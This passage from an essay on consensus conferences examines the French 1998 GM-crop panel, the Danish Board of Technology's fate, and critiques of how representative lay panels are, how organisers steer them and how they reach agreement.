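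The citizens surprised the organisers by interrupting their teachers and making experts go back to points they had skipped. They questioned 27 experts, wrote their report in about 20 hours, working through the night, and presented it on 22 June. Many observers summed up the report as "yes, but". The panel did not oppose modified crops in principle, but it asked for reliable labelling, with modified and ordinary products kept apart along the whole food chain, and a place in the regulatory system for representatives of society. It also wanted more public research on ecological risks, new laws on liability for later harm, and an end to the use of antibiotic-resistance genes as markers in modified plants. Some members favoured a moratorium until the government met these conditions.

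Le Déaut submitted his own report eight days later. He agreed with most of this, but wanted to ban only some of the marker genes, and to keep any citizens' commission separate from the expert committee. The government announced its policy on 30 July:

- It approved two more varieties of maize.
- It imposed a two-year moratorium on plants such as oilseed rape that can cross with other species.
- It would judge plants with antibiotic-resistance genes case by case.
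- It promised labelling, a system for tracing modified plants, closer monitoring of crops and a more open risk assessment.

The government never replied explicitly to the citizens' report. Marris and Joly find that its later positions were essentially the same as those of November 1997, though somewhat stronger on labelling and tracing. Civil servants told them that the conference had still had an influence, because the panel had backed the government up. Marris and Joly largely agree, concluding that the conference consolidated an emerging policy and gave it legitimacy when not everyone in government supported it.

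The panel's influence is easier to judge where its requests went beyond existing policy. The panel asked for liability laws, which had played little part in the earlier debate, but the July measures contained nothing on liability. The government also rejected the panel's advice on marker genes that summer because it considered the risk minor.

Later developments were more favourable. In June 1999 France called for a halt to new EU approvals of modified crops, and approvals in effect stopped. New public research money went to social and economic effects as well as risks to health and the environment. Within France, though, the authorities still restricted information on where field trials were held, and had not yet brought more citizens into the regulatory system. Marris and Joly also say that the months of waiting for the conference drew new groups into the debate and forced companies to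 take a position. This happened because the government had promised a conference and suspended decisions, so the effect would probably have been much the same whatever the panel wrote.

### Three countries, three uses

In *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, Dryzek and Tucker (2008) compared consensus conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. They examined how each was set up, how legitimate people thought it was, and how it affected policy and public debate. They attributed the differences to the countries' political systems.

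| Country | Political system | Use of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Actively inclusive: the state brings groups and citizens into policymaking | Integrative: the panel feeds into the ordinary political process |
| France | Exclusive: the state keeps most groups out | Managerial: officials use the panel to handle a problem |
| United States | Passively inclusive: groups can get in, but have to organise themselves | Advocacy: organisers use the panel to press a case from outside |

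The French label fits what Marris and Joly describe, and the American one fits a country where outside groups ran the conferences and Guston found no discernible effect on policy from the first. Keeping to one topic also removes one obvious reason for the results to differ. But with only one country for each type of system, the comparison can't separate the effect of the system from everything else that differed. The French conference, for example, was rushed and followed a decision the government had already announced, and a conference held under those conditions might look managerial in Denmark too.

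The organisers' choices also matter. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* (2001) compares the French event with a Swiss one on electricity held a month earlier, and finds that the democratic content of a conference depends heavily on how the organisers frame the issue at the start. A single country can also use the format in several ways, as Japan did with its research trials, its ministry-funded conference and the one in Hokkaido. The three uses therefore describe what a conference can be for more convincingly than they predict what it will become in a given country. An "integrative" conference is also not necessarily influential, since Horst and Irwin could find few direct effects in Denmark.

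### What happened to the Board

The Danish model depended on a public body with a legal duty to inform parliament, and that body did not last. The government listed the Board for closure in 2002. Four months later, 14 citizens met in the parliament building to discuss genetic testing, as Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference* (2020) describes. The conference on environmental economics followed in May 2003. The last one that Horst and Irwin mention, in 2005, was part of a larger European project with outside funding. They report that the Board and the Council of Ethics both had substantial budget cuts in the decade before 2010 and felt they were getting less attention from politicians and the public.

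Sources date the Board's end to either 2011 or 2012 because it happened in two steps. The public Board lost its legal basis in late 2011, and a private non-profit, the Danish Board of Technology Foundation (Fonden Teknologirådet), took over its work in June 2012. The foundation works with public authorities, associations and companies on projects in areas such as climate adaptation and health. In its first year it coordinated a consultation on biodiversity with 3,000 citizens in 25 countries. According to Participedia, it still uses consensus conferences, but without the statutory role that gave the earlier panels access to parliament.

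## Can fifteen citizens speak for the public, and who steers them?

The Danish panels had a channel to parliament, but their members were unelected. Critics doubt that such a small group can speak for anyone else. They also suspect that much of what a panel writes comes from the organisers, who choose the topic and propose the experts, or from the pressure to produce one joint text.

### What a panel of fifteen can represent

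Scheufele, who studies science communication, argues in *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End?* (2011) that a small group of volunteers can never represent the distribution of opinion in the general population. Scheufele traces the problem to the Board's own criteria, which called for a representative panel but also for members who were open-minded and interested in debating the topic. The second requirement excludes the many people who do not want to spend several weekends on a topic such as food irradiation.

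Even if the Board drew 15 people at random and all of them came, so small a panel could easily miss a minority view. If 10 percent of the population hold some view, each member has a 90 percent chance of not holding it, so the chance that nobody on the panel holds it is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 percent. For a view that only 5 percent hold, the chance is 46 percent. The Board would need 29 people to bring the risk of missing the 10 percent view below one in twenty.

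A panel of fifteen is also a poor guide to which side has the majority. If the population is evenly split, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 15), or about 25 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for a survey of 1,000 people. An evenly divided country could produce a panel with 4 supporters of a technology, or one with 11. If 60 percent of the population supported it, supporters would still be in the minority on about one panel in five.

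These figures describe an ideal draw. The Board's staff could do better than chance by balancing the panel by age, sex and occupation, which helps when opinions vary with those traits. But choosing from volunteers adds a bias that the figures leave out. If people with a view held by 10 percent of the public are half as likely to apply as everyone else, they make up about 5 percent of the applicants, and a random draw of 15 applicants misses them 44 percent of the time. Sending out more invitations doesn't help, because the same kinds of people stay away.

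Scheufele's evidence of such a bias comes from a deliberative poll, a related format in which a random sample answers a survey, meets for a weekend of discussion and answers again. Of the 869 Americans in the initial sample, 300 attended, and they were more interested in politics and talked about it more than those who didn't attend. These results don't show how Danish volunteers differed from their neighbours, but a consensus conference took eight days, so the bias was probably at least as large.

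Involving more people doesn't settle whether participants speak for the public either. In 2003 the British government sponsored several hundred open meetings on genetically modified crops, which drew more than 20,000 people. Levidow recounts that most speakers were critical or sceptical, and that an industry coalition complained that activists had hijacked the exercise.

Sclove's case for citizen panels, which doesn't depend on sampling, is that laypeople have very little representation in the politics of technology and that a panel lets some of them form an informed judgement on a complex subject. In Sclove's view, they are good at explaining ethical concerns and value judgements, and they bring experience that experts tend to leave out or undervalue. The panel's advice is meant to complement expert analysis. Since it isn't binding, elected members can weigh it against everything else they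 know about their voters.

The method's supporters and critics now agree that the panel is not statistically representative. Klüver (2025), the Board's long-time advocate of the method, describes the panel in *The Consensus Conference* as having "wide diversity (not representativity)". Supporters have not always been so careful. David Rejeski's preface to Sclove's report describes participatory technology assessment as engaging "a representative group of laypeople".

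I think one panel's final document can still show that people with no professional stake found a concern serious after hearing the evidence, and it can set out their reasons. It can't show how many other people share the concern, and a concern's absence from the document shows very little. Sclove also defends participation as a democratic right, but this argument is weaker for a panel of fifteen. Everyone else is just as entitled to take part, and they gain little from the right unless the panel represents them in some way.

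An intermediate claim is that a panel shows what the public would think if it were better informed. One conference can't support this, but several that reached similar conclusions might. Marris and Joly find that panels typically set conditions for a technology, mostly about the institutions that control it, and seldom give a plain yes or no. But the panels also shared a procedure, and asking panels for recommendations will tend to produce conditions. Scheufele adds that carefully moderated discussions reveal little about how people argue elsewhere.

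Choosing the citizens by lottery would remove some of the staff's discretion but not all of the bias. *Conclusions and Outlook* (Schweizer, Renn and Webler, 2025) compares eight formats for citizen participation and concludes that random selection makes a process fairer but may still miss the most alienated people unless organisers reach out to and support them. *Book Analyses Methods for Fair Citizen Participation* (RIFS, 2026), the announcement of the book by the authors' institute, recommends separate formats for such groups, such as focus groups.

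### Who decides what the panel hears?

Marris and Joly quote Derrick Purdue, a critic of the 1994 British conference on plant biotechnology. He asked who decides who takes part and what the issues are, and what counts as relevant knowledge. He also asked whether anyone has to pay attention to the result, or whether staging a consultation is enough.

In the Danish practice, the citizens had much more control over the questions and the final text than over the topic and their background paper. The Board had chosen the topic before they arrived, and its planning committee had approved the paper. Klüver's claim that the citizens control every phase, from framing the topic to presenting the report, is therefore too strong.

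In Britain, the choice of topic was a compromise. According to Levidow, the research council that paid for the conference was reluctant at first, but agreed because crops seemed the least contentious area of biotechnology. Two members of the steering committee then tried unsuccessfully to keep "extreme" opponents of biotechnology off the list of experts.

Levidow mainly criticises the roles that people had to play. Citizens asked questions and experts answered them, which in Purdue's view encouraged the panel to approach the subject "from an exaggerated position of innocence and ignorance". In the public session, the chairman tended to treat supporters of biotechnology as knowledgeable about many aspects of it, while campaigners had to prove their expertise. Among themselves, panel members had worried about who controlled the technology and research priorities, but Levidow argues that their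 report reduced these worries to questions of safety controls and patents.

Levidow attended only the public conclusion and relied on Purdue and others for the rest, so this account partly relays the views of other critics. Some of the panel's behaviour also suggests independence. It opposed any extension of patent rights and asked for compulsory labelling, both contrary to government policy. Marris and Joly note that when campaign groups accused the organisers of manipulating the panel, it excluded every representative of the steering committee, including its own facilitator, from the writing of its report. That rules out direct control over the wording, but not the influence Levidow had in mind, which would have worked earlier, by shaping which questions the citizens considered sensible.

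The French conference of 1998 offers better evidence of this kind of influence. The organisers drew up a list of themes from a member of parliament's private hearings with experts and gave it to the citizens' teachers to cover. The panel also had to choose its witnesses from the people at those hearings. The organisers regarded university and public-sector scientists as neutral and used them as teachers, while campaign groups wanted the citizens to hear conflicting accounts from the start. Many of these scientists argued that public research was disinterested and private research was not. The panel then asked for more state money for biotechnology research, to "guarantee its independence" from private companies. Marris and Joly see the organisers' assumptions in this recommendation, which does match them closely, though the citizens may have thought so anyway.

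Like the organisers, several scientists, Greens and campaigners at the same conference put pressure on the panel. They urged it to call for a moratorium, and some of its members did.

New Zealand held consensus conferences on plant biotechnology in 1996 and on biotechnological pest control in 1999. Joanna Goven, a political scientist there, traces the new enthusiasm for dialogue partly to unexpected and lasting public opposition to some uses of biotechnology, in *Dialogue, governance, and biotechnology* (2006). Levidow draws on Goven's argument that under this style of government the public stops being the final judge and becomes, at best, one stakeholder among many. Running a panel well doesn't answer that objection, which is about what governments do with panels. But the objection applies less to the Danish arrangement than to most, because the panel reported to an elected parliament that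 kept the power to decide.

### Economists before a lay panel, 2003

Blok followed the conference on environmental economics from the audience, analysed its documents and interviewed the project coordinator by telephone. Observers could not attend the panel's private discussions, so Blok inferred which experts had persuaded the citizens by comparing the experts' testimony with the final document.

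The subject was politically contentious. A new government had promised "more environment for money" and set up an institute that relied largely on cost-benefit analysis, headed by Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician and well-known critic of environmentalists. The Board asked about the method's strengths and weaknesses to avoid a quarrel for or against it. In its background material, the Board assumed that environmental economics would become more influential. Blok thinks this assumption made outright rejection look naive, but doesn't accuse the Board of bias.

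The planning committee drew up the list from which the citizens chose their experts. Of the 19 who appeared, nine were economists by training, and seven of those specialised in environmental economics. The others included natural scientists, political scientists, a member of parliament, a conservationist, a representative of the Council of Ethics and an environmental sociologist. None of the 19 experts called themselves an ecological economist, although Denmark had several.

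Two of the dissenters seem to have mattered most. A natural scientist argued that the economists' idea of uncertainty was too narrow because it left out dangers nobody had yet thought of, and recommended the precautionary principle. The sociologist, who knew the economists' survey methods from experience, objected that asking people what they would pay for nature treats them as consumers, not citizens.

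She also proposed a discount rate of zero. The discount rate determines how much less a future cost counts than a present one. At 3 percent a year, damage worth 100 kroner in fifty years counts as about 23 kroner today, while at zero it counts as the full 100. The economists could not accept zero without giving up much of their method, and their replies revealed how far they disagreed with one another about the right rate.

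The citizens concluded that the method was a useful practical tool, provided that analysts stated uncertainties publicly, other disciplines helped design and check the studies, and politicians set the goals. They noted the disagreement over discount rates and wanted an agreed standard, because they feared manipulation. Parts of the sociologist's testimony reappeared almost word for word in their conclusions. The representatives of ethics and conservation had less visible influence, which Blok attributes to their vaguer arguments. Critics apparently needed technical credibility as well as moral objections to influence the citizens.

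This is good evidence that the choice of experts affects the result, but weaker evidence of steering, because the organisers had proposed people who could attack the method, and the citizens sided with them on many points. We also can't tell whether the sociologist changed the citizens' minds or helped them express what they already thought. The coordinator reported that the panel lost some respect for the economists for not listening to its concerns. Some of the economists later complained that the citizens would not listen.

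As for Purdue's last question, the parliamentary group on environmental policy did not discuss the panel's statement. The coordinator called this lack of interest disappointing and unusual.

Blok recommends that organisers keep the framing as open as possible and look for experts with both technical and ethical knowledge. Scheufele objects that any way of presenting an issue frames it. That is true, but Blok asked only for a framing that participants could contest. The practical lesson is probably to let opponents of a technology help write the background paper and nominate experts.

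### Does the panel have to agree?

When a panel must write a single text, that text may leave out the minority's objections and the reasons behind them, and readers may mistake a compromise for conviction. Talkative members could make this worse. In the deliberative polls that Scheufele cites, the five most outspoken people in each group made more than half of the comments, and the five quietest made less than 8 percent.

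Those figures don't come from consensus conferences, where facilitators have more time to draw people out. But quiet members of a deliberative poll still fill in their own questionnaires at the end. On a lay panel, the joint text is all the public sees, so an imbalance in the discussion could do more damage.

According to Purdue, whose account Levidow repeats, the organisers of the 1994 British conference told the panel to present a single report with no minority views. Under the looser Danish guidelines of 1999, quoted by Marris and Joly, panels were to seek the widest possible agreement and allow minority opinions only where the discussion had revealed very wide differences. The report might therefore omit milder disagreements.

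Panels that have used this freedom include the Danish genome panel of 1989, the Hokkaido panel and the French panel. But recording a split has risks. Opponents of genetically modified crops often quoted the French members' call for a moratorium without its conditions.

The French organisers also dropped the word "consensus" and called their event a citizens' conference. Everyone involved, including the groups that boycotted it, agreed that the Danish name would suggest heavy-handed manipulation. They expected French citizens to debate without agreeing. Yet the facilitator gave the panel instructions practically identical to the Board's, so the procedure changed little.

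Scholars still differ on what kind of agreement a panel reaches. *Fairness and Competence in Citizen Participation*, a volume published in January 2026, gives each format one chapter by an advocate and one by a critic (Renn, Webler and Schweizer, 2025, *Introduction*). Klüver wrote the advocate's chapter on the consensus conference, and Perko wrote the critic's. Perko (2025, *The Danish Consensus Conference*) describes consensus as a shared understanding that emerges from deliberation, not from a majority vote or negotiation. Blok, by contrast, thought the 2003 text was most probably a product of negotiation and compromise. Perko's criteria for assessing the format include whether members have equal opportunities and how the group decides that it has finished. These are the right questions to ask about a closed writing session, but they are also the hardest to check from outside.

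The editors, Schweizer and colleagues, conclude that no single format suits every context and that a representative group can still be unequal if organisers ignore who is heard and who has power.

There is little research on the discussions themselves. Takeuchi (2021), in *A survey of methods for evaluating mini-publics*, reviewed 29 evaluations published between 2004 and 2019. Only six dealt with consensus conferences or technology assessment, and independent researchers had carried out few of the 29. One evaluation, of a Canadian-style mix of citizens' jury and consensus conference about stored biological samples, found that disagreement improved the deliberation. Scheufele reports mixed findings on whether having to write a joint report makes members' views more or less extreme.

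Blok would give up consensus as the aim in intractable disputes and value the conference for revealing experts' disagreements. That would suit the 2003 case, where the dispute over discount rates was among the most useful things the citizens heard. A less drastic remedy would be for panels to print how many members supported each recommendation, as the 1989 panel did for its screening law.
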